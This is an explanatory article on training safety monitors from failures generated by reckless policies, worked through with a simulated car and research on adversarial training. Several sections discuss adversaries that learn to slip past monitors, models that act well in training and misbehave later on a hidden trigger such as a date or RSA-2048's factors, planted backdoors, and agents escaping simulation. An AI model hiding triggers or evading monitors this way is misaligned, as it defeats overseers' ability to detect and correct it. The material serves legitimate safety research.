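# Training a safety monitor on failures produced by a deliberately reckless policy

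## Why a monitor might be taught by a reckless driver

A safety monitor is a model that watches another automated system and raises an alarm when that system is heading towards a failure. It needs examples of failures to learn from, and one way to get them is to cause failures deliberately. Suppose a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules) drives a simulated car well. Engineers train a second network to crash the same car, then train a third, the monitor, on recordings of both until it can tell when the driving is dangerous. The second network is only ever used in the simulator, and the monitor is used to watch the first network as it drives.

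The car is an illustration. Developers have applied the same idea to filters that screen text and to programs that check the reasoning of language models, but the car example covers most of the difficulties and vocabulary.

### The parts and their names

The network that drives the car is a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action from what the system currently observes. A driving policy takes in camera images or positions and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. Developers often train one by trial and error, which is called *reinforcement learning*. The policy acts and receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Many of these algorithms also train a *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come.

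An ordinary driver is trained with reward for progress along the road. Rewarding collisions instead produces a *reckless policy*, and a script or an instruction to misbehave can also produce one. A reckless policy produces *failures*, which are outcomes that someone has defined in advance as unacceptable.

The monitor is usually a *classifier*, a model that sorts its inputs into classes, in this case "dangerous" and "acceptable". It learns from labeled examples, and the labels may record either who was driving or how the drive ended. The *detection rate* is the share of real failures on which the monitor raises an alarm; the rest are misses. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable cases on which it raises an alarm. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that always raises an alarm has a perfect detection rate but also flags every acceptable case.

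Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured both numbers for a simulated car. Their monitor was not a trained network at all. It used laser range readings to estimate the distance and relative speed of whatever lay ahead, and it braked when the car came too close. (A mechanism that overrides an action in this way is a *shield*.) They call the detection rate "coverage", and they count a success only if the braking averted the crash, so an alarm that came too late was a miss. With that definition the safety of the whole vehicle follows from a short formula:

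crashes per km with the monitor = crashes per km without it × (1 − detection rate)

For the least trained version of their driver, in default traffic, this gives 0.95 × (1 − 0.76), or about 0.23 crashes per kilometre.

### The cost of waiting for failures

A classifier needs examples of both classes, and a good driver supplies almost none of the dangerous one. The arithmetic is simple. If a policy fails with probability ε on each mile, independently of the other miles, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is

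$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

A car that fails at a rate of ε per mile has about a 37% chance of driving 1/ε miles without a failure. So a clean record of that length is only weak evidence that the failure rate is below ε, and a developer who wants 95% confidence needs about 3/ε miles without a failure.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a carmaker that decides one accident with its car at fault outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles, and the company must test-drive it for at least that distance to be reasonably confident that it does. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to establish their rate of road deaths with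 95% confidence. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it does no worse, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years at 25 miles an hour, day and night. If the fleet's true rate were also 1.09, measuring it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same 100 cars.

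Training a classifier takes more driving than testing does, because it requires many failures, while testing can rely on miles driven without one. If a car fails at a rate of ε per mile, collecting k failures takes about k/ε miles on average. Collecting a thousand crashes from a car that crashes once per 100 million miles would take about 100 billion miles.

Real fleets are nowhere near that. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. It says its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 47, which leaves about three. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so someone else may have been at fault in some of those three. Waymo's September 2026 update covers more than 270 million miles and reports a 95% reduction. These are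 the company's own comparisons, but the crash reports behind them are public.

A developer can get more examples by counting less severe crashes as failures. If any reported injury counts, the figures through March imply roughly 155 crashes instead of three. But this adds more examples of some *failure modes*, groups of failures that share a cause or pattern, than of others. Waymo's cars had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag went off, where human drivers would have had about 45. A monitor trained only on this fleet's data would therefore have no examples of a robotaxi hitting a wall hard enough to set off an airbag.

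### Where else failures can come from

The easiest failures to collect are those left over from training, because a policy crashes often while it learns and the developer may already have the recordings. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on this kind of data, in simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. They say their approach assumes that agents from earlier in training fail more often than the finished agent, but in related ways. They acknowledge that the method is not enough if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the early ones.

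Terrosi and colleagues give some reason to worry about that assumption. They saved five versions of a driving policy during training and ran the same monitor with each. Between the second version and the fifth, crashes without the monitor fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre in default traffic, but the monitor's detection rate also fell, from 0.76 to 0.57. The driver had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have stopped, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones it couldn't stop. When they doubled the number of other vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second with the monitor off, but 18% more often with it on.

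Nobody had trained this monitor on early crashes, so the result doesn't refute Uesato and colleagues. It does show that the mix of failures can shift as a policy improves, but not how often that happens. The result comes from one training run of a driver that, at its best, still crashed about every three and a half kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have proved that the effect exists.

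Engineers can also script faults by hand, such as holding the steering a few degrees off, delaying the brake by a second, or sending the car through a red light. They then know exactly what went wrong and when, which is a great advantage, but the collection contains only the faults they thought of. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, recommend planted flaws for a narrower purpose, which is to test the detector. Researchers implant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether the detection method finds it. This is a sensible minimum, since a detector that misses a flaw its own developers planted is unlikely to find one they don't know about, though finding the planted flaw is much weaker evidence that it will find unknown ones.

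People who search for errors can find failures that no script anticipated. A tester might keep rewriting a violent passage until a text filter lets it through, and the developer then adds that version to the training data. This takes human labour, and the failures found depend on the testers' patience and ingenuity.

A policy rewarded for failing automates the search for failures. If it receives a reward of 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, reinforcement learning pushes it towards crashes. Uesato and colleagues use the fact that, if a late failure earns the same reward as an early one, the expected reward from any starting point is the probability of failing from there. A critic trained on that reward therefore already gives a rough estimate of danger.

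The estimated danger depends on which policy is driving. In Uesato and colleagues' set-up, the adversary chooses only the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track, and the ordinary agent drives, so the estimate is the ordinary agent's own chance of failing. When a reckless policy drives, the same calculation gives the chance of a crash *if the reckless policy keeps driving*, which can be close to 1 even on an empty, straight road.

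A second drawback of rewarding crashes is that the reward doesn't encourage variety or realism. The easiest way to earn it is probably to drive at full throttle into the nearest wall. Ten thousand recordings of that would contain only one failure mode, and a competent driver is unlikely to fail that way. The designer has to add something to the reward that keeps the reckless policy's driving close enough to ordinary driving to be instructive.

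### Bad driver or bad traffic

The phrase "adversarial driving" can refer to two different experiments. In one, the reckless policy replaces the ordinary driver in the monitored car, and the monitor learns what it looks like when that car is driven badly. In the other, the ordinary driver keeps control while a hostile road user creates a dangerous situation, for example by cutting in or braking hard just in front. Any failure is then the ordinary driver's own, but in a situation it would rarely meet otherwise.

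A reckless stand-in can show a monitor how a car behaves when its driver speeds or drifts out of lane, but the ordinary driver may never make those mistakes. Hostile traffic causes mistakes that the ordinary driver does make, though possibly only in situations that never occur on real roads. These mistakes may still be scarce, because a very good driver may cope with most of what the hostile traffic does.

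Terrosi and colleagues varied the driver and the traffic separately. They made the traffic denser rather than more hostile, by doubling the 15 vehicles, the 30 pedestrians, or both. With the fifth version of the driver, doubling the vehicles raised the crash rate without the monitor from 0.29 to 0.51 per kilometre, but raised the monitor's detection rate only from 0.57 to 0.60. Replacing the second version of the driver with the fifth had changed the detection rate by 19 percentage points. In this one simulation, the driver affected the detection rate more than the density of the traffic did. A monitor trained on a stand-in is deliberately trained on a different driver from the one it will monitor, so it would help to know how closely the stand-in's failures resemble the real driver's.

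### One reckless policy, or a moving one

The simplest schedule is to train the reckless policy once, freeze it, record its failures and train the monitor on the recordings. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But the monitor sees failures from only one policy, so it may learn that policy's habits (perhaps a characteristic wobble before a swerve) instead of general signs of danger.

In each round of *alternating training*, developers update the reckless policy against the current monitor, rewarding crashes that set off no alarm, and then update the monitor on the new crashes. Each round therefore targets failures the monitor still misses. Hendrycks and colleagues call for a similar adaptive competition in the search for backdoors (hidden misbehaviours that a particular trigger switches on), with researchers acting as both attackers and auditors. Alternating training takes more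 computation, and its end point is less certain. The reckless policy may also drift towards failures so strange that they evade the monitor but don't matter in practice.

The case for alternating training is clearest when the monitor will face a real opponent, such as a person trying to get text past a filter. An ordinary driving policy isn't trained to evade the monitor, but its failures can change whenever its developers train it further. Neither schedule accounts for those changes unless someone retests the monitor on the new version.

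### What to ask of any such monitor

A simulator can label failures automatically, but its rule may be crude. Terrosi and colleagues count every collision alike, though they note that scraping a fence at 10 km/h is less serious than hitting a group of pedestrians at 50 km/h. Text has no collisions to detect, so human raters or another model must judge what counts as a failure, and the monitor inherits their mistakes.

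The easiest test for the monitor to pass uses fresh recordings of the same reckless policy. The test that counts uses real failures of the ordinary policy, but these are scarce, which is why the reckless policy was attractive. It is also unsafe to assume that detection rates measured with one driver hold for another. If Terrosi and colleagues had assumed that the second driver's detection rates still held for the fifth, they would have predicted about 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic conditions. The simulation gave 0.174.

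Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors that combine a high detection rate with few false alarms, because operators who hear too many alarms stop heeding them. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many alarms. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the rate was between 0.004 and 0.010, and the monitor checked the road ten times per simulated second. If the rate is per check, as their description suggests, a rate of 0.006 means a false alarm about every 17 seconds of safe driving. Those alarms were harmless in the simulation because the experimenters enabled the emergency brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, but on a road each one could make the car stop suddenly in front of another.

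## What theory says such a monitor can learn

What a monitor learns from a reckless policy's recordings depends on how the developer labels them. A *source label* records whether the reckless policy or an ordinary one produced an example. An *outcome label* records whether the example was a failure, regardless of which policy produced it. The developer already knows which policy produced each example, but outcome labels require a judge, such as a collision detector in a simulator or a person reading text. Using only source labels avoids the need for a judge, but it trains the monitor to predict which policy produced an example rather than whether the example was a failure.

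### Labels that record who was driving

Write x for whatever the monitor sees, for example a ten-second clip of driving. Let a(x) be the density of x in the reckless policy's recordings (roughly, how often clips like x turn up there), and let n(x) be the density in the ordinary policy's recordings. If the developer trains on equal numbers of clips from each, then among all the training clips that look like x, the share that came from the reckless policy is

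$$s(x)=\frac{a(x)}{a(x)+n(x)}.$$

The best possible classifier outputs this share. To see why, suppose a share p of the clips like x are labeled "reckless" and the classifier outputs q for them. Under the usual training objective, its average loss on those clips is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p.

The formula has no term for danger. Suppose the reckless policy harmlessly keeps to the left of its lane in 40% of its clips, and the ordinary driver does so in 1%. If nothing else distinguishes the clips that show this habit, they score 0.40/0.41, or about 0.98. Suppose also that the ordinary driver occasionally brakes too late at a hidden crossing and crashes. The reckless policy never makes that mistake, perhaps because it has always crashed before it gets there, so a(x) is 0 and the clip of a real crash scores 0. That score is correct given the source labels, which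 mark every clip from the ordinary driver as "acceptable", including its crashes.

In deployment the ordinary policy is always the one driving, so the true probability that the reckless policy produced a clip is zero. The score is still useful if the ratio a(x)/n(x) rises and falls with danger, and in one case it does so perfectly. Suppose the reckless policy drives exactly as the ordinary policy does on the trips that end in failure. Let f(x) be the ordinary policy's probability of failure given x, and ε its overall failure rate. Bayes' rule then gives a(x) = n(x)f(x)/ε, and the score becomes

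$$s(x)=\frac{f(x)}{f(x)+\varepsilon}.$$

This ranks clips by danger. A clip of average danger scores 0.5, and one 99 times as dangerous as average scores 0.99. So the ideal reckless policy for source labels would drive the way the ordinary driver does when it fails. The more a real reckless policy differs from that, the more of its style the monitor learns. But a developer who could build the ideal policy would already know how the ordinary driver fails.

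### Labels that record how the drive ended

With outcome labels, the same argument leads to a different target, the probability of failure given x, which is the share of failures among clips that look like x. If the clip shows the whole event, this probability does not depend on who drove, because the clip itself shows whether the car crashed. The developer can therefore mix recordings from any number of policies, in any proportion, without changing the right answer for any clip.

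Early warnings need more care because, if the clip ends three seconds before a possible crash, the outcome depends on which policy drives for those three seconds. One remedy is to return control to the ordinary policy when the clip ends and label the clip by what happens next. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor has a milder form of this problem because it learned from earlier, less robust versions of the agent.

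With outcome labels, the monitor is less accurate in situations the reckless policy never reached. The hidden crossing still has a right answer, but the training set may hold thousands of clips in which the ordinary driver passes it safely and none in which it brakes late. The network then has to infer from other kinds of crash what a dangerous approach looks like. It may do this well, but the training data has no examples that would correct it if it were wrong.

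### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a car has three failure modes, and the monitor's detection rate for each depends on how many examples of that mode it was trained on.

| Failure mode | Share of real failures | Share of the reckless policy's failures | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Drifting out of lane | 30% | 5% | 60% |
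| Late braking at a hidden crossing | 10% | 0% | 5% |

The monitor catches 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 93%, of the reckless policy's failures. It catches 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 75.5%, of real failures. A developer who tested it only on fresh recordings of the reckless policy would expect it to miss about 7 failures in 100, but it would miss about 25 in 100 real failures.

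More recordings of the same policy would help very little. Even if they raised the detection of speeding to 100%, the monitor's score would rise to 98% on the reckless policy's failures but only to 78.5% on real failures. Raising the detection of drifting from 60% to 95% would bring the score on real failures to 86%, but the score on the reckless policy's failures would rise only from 93% to 95%. A developer who tunes the monitor on the reckless policy's failures would therefore choose to improve the detection of speeding, which helps less on real failures.

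Drifting is six times as common among real failures as among reckless ones, so each percentage point of missed drifting adds six times as much to the miss rate on real failures as to the miss rate on reckless ones. In general, if no kind of failure is more than R times as common among real failures as among reckless ones, the miss rate on real failures is at most R times the miss rate on reckless ones. If every kind made up at least half as large a share of the reckless failures as of the real ones, R would be at most 2. Late braking never appears among the reckless failures, so a monitor's score on them is no evidence of how well it detects late braking.

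Even 75.5% is optimistic, because it assumes that speeding looks the same under both drivers. A reckless policy might speed at 150 km/h in a residential street, while the ordinary driver fails by taking a wet bend slightly too fast. Checking the figure directly requires real failures, but not a vast number. Out of 30, a monitor that detects 75.5% would catch about 23 on average, compared with the 28 expected from the test on reckless failures, and chance would typically move that count by two or three. If the car fails on one trip in 10,000, collecting 30 failures takes about 300,000 trips.

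The same failure rate also affects what fraction of alarms are real. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of acceptable trips, 10,000 trips will produce about 100 false alarms and one failure, which the monitor detects with probability 0.755. So about one alarm in 133 is real. Perfect detection would improve this only to one in 101. For half of the alarms to be real with detection at 0.755, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 13,000 acceptable trips.

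Developers usually balance the classes for training, which hides this problem. In a test set that is half failures, about 99% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. The monitor's scores also need correcting because failures are much rarer on the road. When failures and acceptable trips are equally common, a score of 0.99 means the odds of a failure are 99 to 1. On the road, where acceptable trips outnumber failures by 9,999 to 1, the same score means odds of about 1 to 101, or a failure probability of roughly 1%.

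### Searching for catastrophes before deployment

The example assumes a reckless policy that is trained once and then frozen. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the more ambitious approach of searching for failures until none remain. His *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

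In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each produces a transcript (everything the agent observed and did) and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can show any transcript, including an invented one, to a judge who says whether it is catastrophic. The agent cannot consult the judge while acting in the world, because there is no time. Christiano measures a method by its probability of catastrophe and by the reward it earns if no catastrophe happens.

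Before each real episode, the developer runs the agent in every possible environment. If any transcript is catastrophic, the developer adds it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, retrains the agent, and repeats the process. The real episode begins only when none of the transcripts are catastrophic.

Christiano says it is easy to prove that this process ends if the agent is a competent learner. Each catastrophe the search finds is a mistake the agent learns from, and a competent learner makes a limited number of mistakes before it reaches a policy that avoids catastrophes. The number of catastrophes found is at most the time needed to learn the best such policy, plus the number of episodes.

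Christiano retrains the agent, but the argument also applies to a separate monitor if a "catastrophe" means a real failure that the monitor doesn't flag. Suppose the developer starts with a million candidate monitors, at least one of them perfect, and follows their majority vote. Whenever the majority gets a case wrong, the developer discards every candidate that voted with it, which is at least half of them. After 19 mistakes, only a perfect candidate is left. The argument fails if the developer forgets old mistakes, because discarded candidates could then come back. It also requires examples of acceptable driving, since otherwise a monitor that always raises an alarm would count as perfect.

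All of this depends on the search, which cannot be exhaustive. Even an environment that only answers yes or no at each of 100 steps can produce about 10³⁰ different sequences. Christiano therefore replaces the search with an adversary, a second learner that plays the part of the environment. The adversary earns +1 if the transcript is catastrophic and −1 otherwise. Each catastrophe goes into the agent's training data, and the agent moves on to a real episode only after the adversary has failed N times in a row.

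That stopping rule gives weaker assurance than the exhaustive search did. An adversary that wins 1% of its games will lose 300 in a row about 5% of the time. A long losing streak is also evidence only about this adversary, and the real environment may contain situations that it never learned to create. Christiano discusses the game further in an essay on red teams (people or systems whose job is to make another system fail). He sees serious problems with the approach and does not think it can work alone, but he hopes it will work in combination with other techniques.

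### The judge and the possible environments

The judge has to recognise every catastrophe. Christiano thinks a person may be good enough to judge weak systems. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so he wants its judge to be a group of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the system in training. Recognising catastrophes is hardly a problem in the driving example, but it is a serious one for a monitor of long arguments or complicated code, where a judge can easily overlook a failure.

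Christiano also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. In a comment on the post, one reader calls this a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, then some environment produces a catastrophe however the agent acts. For example, no driver could stop in time if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van one metre ahead of the car. Christiano's criteria for the judge partly address this by counting a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. But then the judge has to decide what the driver should have known, which a collision detector cannot do.

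*Online Learning 2*, an analysis of learning with catastrophes, sets out conditions under which an agent can provably learn to avoid them and explains why those conditions are hard to meet. The learner needs a starting hypothesis about where catastrophes lie that contains a grain of truth for every candidate policy, knowledge of the distribution of inputs it will face, and a training phase in which failures do no harm. The last condition fails if the system can get out of its simulation, which is far-fetched for a reckless driving network but a real consideration for a language model trained to misbehave and given access to a computer.

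### Alternating training as a game

Alternating training applies the same idea to the monitor and the reckless policy. Let miss(D, π) be the share of policy π's failures on which monitor D raises no alarm. The developer chooses D to make this small, the adversary chooses π to make it large, and the aim is to solve

$$\min_{D}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathrm{miss}(D,\pi).$$

Here Π is the set of reckless policies that the adversary may use, and D ranges over monitors whose false alarm rate on ordinary driving stays below some limit. This is a *minimax* problem, in which one side minimises the worst that the other can do. If the solution's value is 10%, the monitor misses at most 10% of any mixture of failures that policies in Π can produce. The developer needs to know that Π covers the ordinary driver's failures, but not how often that driver speeds or drifts.

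That is a much stronger guarantee than a frozen reckless policy can provide, but it can reduce the average detection rate. The monitor in the table detects 75.5% of real failures but only 5% of late braking. Suppose the only alternative is a monitor that detects 70% of every mode. If the adversary can produce all three modes, minimax training selects the alternative, although it misses more real failures overall. Whether the alternative is better depends on how much the developer trusts the estimate that late braking makes up only 10% of failures.

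In practice no one can compute the inner maximum. The developer trains an adversary for some number of steps and takes the worst failures it finds, so the measured worst case is at best a lower bound on the true one.

The game may also never settle. For example, a small monitor might be able to watch either the car's speed or its position in the lane, but not both. The adversary begins by speeding, so the developer trains the monitor to watch speed. The adversary then switches to drifting, the developer retrains the monitor to watch lane position, and the adversary goes back to speeding. Each side responds correctly to the other's last move, but the cycle repeats every four moves. The only stable solution is for each side to choose at random between its two options, and the monitor then misses half of the failures.

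A larger network has room to watch both, but it can still cycle between them if each round trains it only on the newest failures. That training doesn't penalise it for forgetting how to recognise speeding, so the ability may fade as its weights change. The remedy is to keep the old adversaries, or at least their recordings, and train on all of them together. Christiano's loop does this by keeping every catastrophe the search finds in the training data. In games with a finite number of options, the two sides' average play provably converges to a minimax solution if each side always plays its best reply to the average of everything the other has done so far. This result applies to the averages rather than to the last monitor trained, and neural networks meet its conditions only loosely.

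The training game has a counterpart after training. If developers optimise the monitored system against the monitor's verdicts, the monitor weakens. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes this argument about helper models in general.

### Failures that no one can construct

Some failures are easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce in training. Christiano's example, which Evan Hubinger discusses in *Relaxed Adversarial Training for Inner Alignment* (2019), uses RSA-2048, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Anyone could check the two primes with a single multiplication, but finding them is beyond current methods. A model that misbehaves only when the primes appear in its input would pass every test an adversary could devise, and might misbehave years later when someone publishes them.

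Hubinger, who wrote the post based on research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, worries most about models that deliberately behave well in training and pursue some other aim afterwards. He points out that such a model could look for something as simple as a date in its input and would not need number theory. A tester can fake a date, but must guess that the date matters and also fake everything else that would reveal the test.

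*Relaxed adversarial training* makes the adversary's task easier by letting it supply a description of an input instead of an actual input. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input, and one example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave badly on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if so. Hubinger takes two requirements for pseudo-inputs from Christiano. A good model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them, and the adversary must be able to easily find one on which the model would behave badly, if any exists. The first requirement rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since no model could behave well on inputs defined by its own bad behaviour.

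Hubinger then replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. For a description α, the penalty is

P(an input fits α in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it fits α).

Suppose that one deployed input in 100,000 will contain the factors and that the model would misbehave on 90% of those. The penalty is the product of the two, 0.000009, which is tiny but can be calculated without factoring anything. This is the probability that an input both fits the description and leads to bad behaviour, so it can never exceed the model's total probability of bad behaviour. It can be much smaller, because if a model has a hundred unrelated triggers, all equally likely, a description of one of them accounts for only 1% of the danger.

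A broader description would cover more cases. Hubinger allows even "an input on which the model is unacceptable", but then the adversary has contributed nothing, and the overseer has to estimate the whole probability that the model is unacceptable. His proposed overseer is a person who can consult the model. Because a bad model might not help to expose its own faults, he says the overseer must be able to see inside the model well enough to understand it, whether by inspecting it after training, training it to be understandable or designing it that way. He thinks the proposal is unlikely to work if no such method exists. Relaxed adversarial training doesn't help a monitor that sees only a system's inputs and outputs, because the evidence about cases nobody has constructed has to come from inside the system.

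The method also targets a narrower range of failures than a driving monitor does. Hubinger considers honest mistakes acceptable, so late braking at a hidden crossing would probably not be a failure he wants to eliminate.

Hubinger also considers a simpler case, a model that misbehaves at random with a small fixed probability. An adversary can't help, because no input is worse than any other. If the model has behaved acceptably on n independent trials, and every failure probability was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next m trials is m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean trials, the chance of a failure is about 50% over the next million trials and about 1% over the next 10,000. He calls this uniform prior conservative. The formula also requires that deployment look exactly like training, which isn't true if the model can tell them apart.

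### Estimating danger without finding it

Hubinger's penalty requires estimating the probability of an event that nobody has seen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Christiano founded, has tried to make that possible. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), ARC observes that current techniques search for inputs on which a model behaves catastrophically, and that there may be far too many inputs to search thoroughly. ARC instead proposes estimating the probability from the network's structure, without finding such an input.

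*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) reported the first tests. It compared four methods of estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular word or word fragment as its top choice, and checked the estimates against true probabilities measured on eight distributions of input text. Two of the methods tried to extrapolate from the network's internal activity, which is closer to what ARC wants. The other two performed better, but they used *importance sampling*, which still depends on finding examples. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* nevertheless presents the general approach as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deliberate deception.

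Importance sampling is worth a closer look, because a reckless policy can serve as an importance sampler. The method draws examples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, and then weights each one by how much more or less likely it is under the real distribution. With a reckless driver, the ordinary driver's failure rate equals the average, over reckless drives, of

$$\frac{n(x)}{a(x)}\times[\text{1 if the drive fails, 0 if it does not}].$$

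So a developer who knows both densities could use recordings of crashes to estimate how often the ordinary driver crashes, even if that driver has never crashed. Reckless drives contain no late braking, so the estimate, like the monitor, would miss the failures that come from it, which are 10% of the total in the worked example. Drives that are rare under the reckless policy but common under the ordinary one also get very large weights, so a few of them can dominate the estimate.

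*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are too small to estimate by plain sampling. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps, each conditional on the one before. If a model reaches each of six levels of severity in a tenth of the cases that reached the previous level, the final probability is 10⁻⁶, which can be estimated without sampling a million cases. For a driver, the levels might be successively shorter distances to the car ahead. The method works well for failures that develop gradually, but poorly for a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, because there are no intermediate levels to measure.

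### What experiments could show

These arguments make several predictions that an experiment could contradict.

1. A monitor with source labels should raise alarms at harmless driving by the reckless policy and miss crashes by the ordinary one. Testing this takes recordings of both policies doing both things. If the monitor separates crashes from safe drives *within* each policy's recordings, it has learned about danger as well as style.

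2. With outcome labels, the detection rate on real failures should be close to the average of the rates for each failure mode, weighted by how common the modes really are. A result well below that average would mean that the reckless policy's version of a mode differs from the real one, as with the two ways of speeding.

3. Ten times as many recordings from one reckless policy should help less than the same number spread over several policies that fail differently. If quantity helps just as much, the monitor is generalising between failure modes better than the worked example assumes.

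4. Alternating training should make it harder for a new adversary to get past the monitor, but it should improve detection of the ordinary policy's failures only where the adversary's failures resemble them. If the developer has discarded old recordings, the adversary from the first round should also do better against the final monitor than it did against the second.

5. If researchers plant a trigger that the adversary cannot construct, more rounds of training on outputs should leave the detection rate for that trigger about where it was. A monitor that can read the system's internal activity has at least some chance of doing better.

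## Simulated agents: learning from weaker agents and from stopped mistakes

An agent that is still learning makes many mistakes, so a developer can train a monitor on them without building a reckless policy. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a monitor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent they wanted to test. Other researchers had a person stop a game-playing agent just before each mistake, or recorded the crashes of a simulated car. The monitors in these experiments learned from outcomes, or from a person's judgement that a bad outcome was about to happen, and not from source labels.

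### Predicting failure before the run starts

Uesato and colleagues used a driving simulator in which a car drove alone on a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. Their humanoid failed if its head dropped below 70 cm. The predictor received only the starting situation (the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose) and a short description of the agent. From these, it estimated the probability that the run would end in failure.

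The finished agents failed too rarely to provide training examples. The typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs, and its whole training had taken fewer than 300,000 runs. The predictor therefore learned from recordings made while the agents were training. Each recording is labeled with its outcome and how far training had progressed. The humanoid recordings also include how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the agent's actions to make it explore.

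Uesato and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why old failures might help. Suppose the probability of failure splits into two factors,

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where x is the starting situation and θ is the agent. The factor g(x) measures how dangerous the situation is, whichever agent faces it, and h(θ) measures how prone the agent is to fail, whatever the situation. If an early version falls once in 1,100 runs and the finished version once in 110,000, then h is 100 times larger for the early version, but g is the same for both. In 110,000 runs the early version falls about 100 times and the finished version about once. If it takes a fixed number of falls to learn g to a given accuracy, the early version supplies them 100 times as fast. In general, an agent that fails r times as often teaches g about r times faster.

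The value of h for the finished agent is still hard to learn because that agent rarely falls. But an error in h multiplies all of that agent's predictions by the same number, so it doesn't change which situation ranks most dangerous.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation is not exactly true. It must break down for a beginner that falls from almost every pose, since its falls show little about which poses are hard. The researchers left out the start of training, when the agents failed very often, and used the last 150,000 runs for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

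### Searching for failures

To find a failure, the search program draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, scores them all with the predictor, and runs the agent only on the one with the highest score. It repeats this until the agent fails. Scoring takes far less compute than running the simulator.

Uesato and colleagues compared this with random testing and with replaying the exact starting situations that caused failures during training. The table gives the expected number of runs needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

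| | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Predictor | Speed-up over random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | nothing to replay | 5 (3–11) | 198 (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 (2,100–3,800) |

The saving in time is smaller because the predictor needs training first. Including training time, the median search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

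The replay results show that the predictor did more than memorize old failures. For one of the five humanoids, replaying every failure from training produced no falls. An agent can learn to cope with the poses it once fell from and still fall from similar ones. In driving, the developers had trained the car on sharper bends than it would meet in the test. Fewer than 20 of its training tracks could have come up in the test, and the car hadn't crashed on any of those.

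*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) later applied two guided search methods to the software of a commercial self-driving truck, in simulation, and found rare failures where random testing found none.

### Estimating risk with an imperfect predictor

The same predictor can guide importance sampling, to estimate how often the agent fails. The program draws a starting situation x at random and accepts it with probability √f(x), which favours dangerous situations. It runs the agent on each accepted situation, and counts each failure with weight Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over ordinary situations. If p(x) is the natural probability of x and f\*(x) is the agent's true chance of failing there, the expected result is

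$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}}{Z}\times f^*(x)\times\frac{Z}{\sqrt{f(x)}}=\sum_x p(x)\,f^*(x),$$

which is the true failure rate. The predictor's output f cancels, so the estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is wrong, provided f is never zero where the agent can fail. A bad predictor makes the estimate noisier instead. The square root is the choice that minimises this noise when the predictor is exactly right.

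Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For driving, the method that used the predictor needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000.

Uesato and colleagues also take these results as evidence that the predictor covers all kinds of failure, because seriously undersampling one kind would make the estimate very noisy. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because an estimate that leaves out one kind of failure entirely, as in the late-braking example, can be only 10% too low, well within a factor of three. They acknowledge that a predictor that underrates some situations will often make the estimate too low, and suggest running random testing alongside as a safeguard, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

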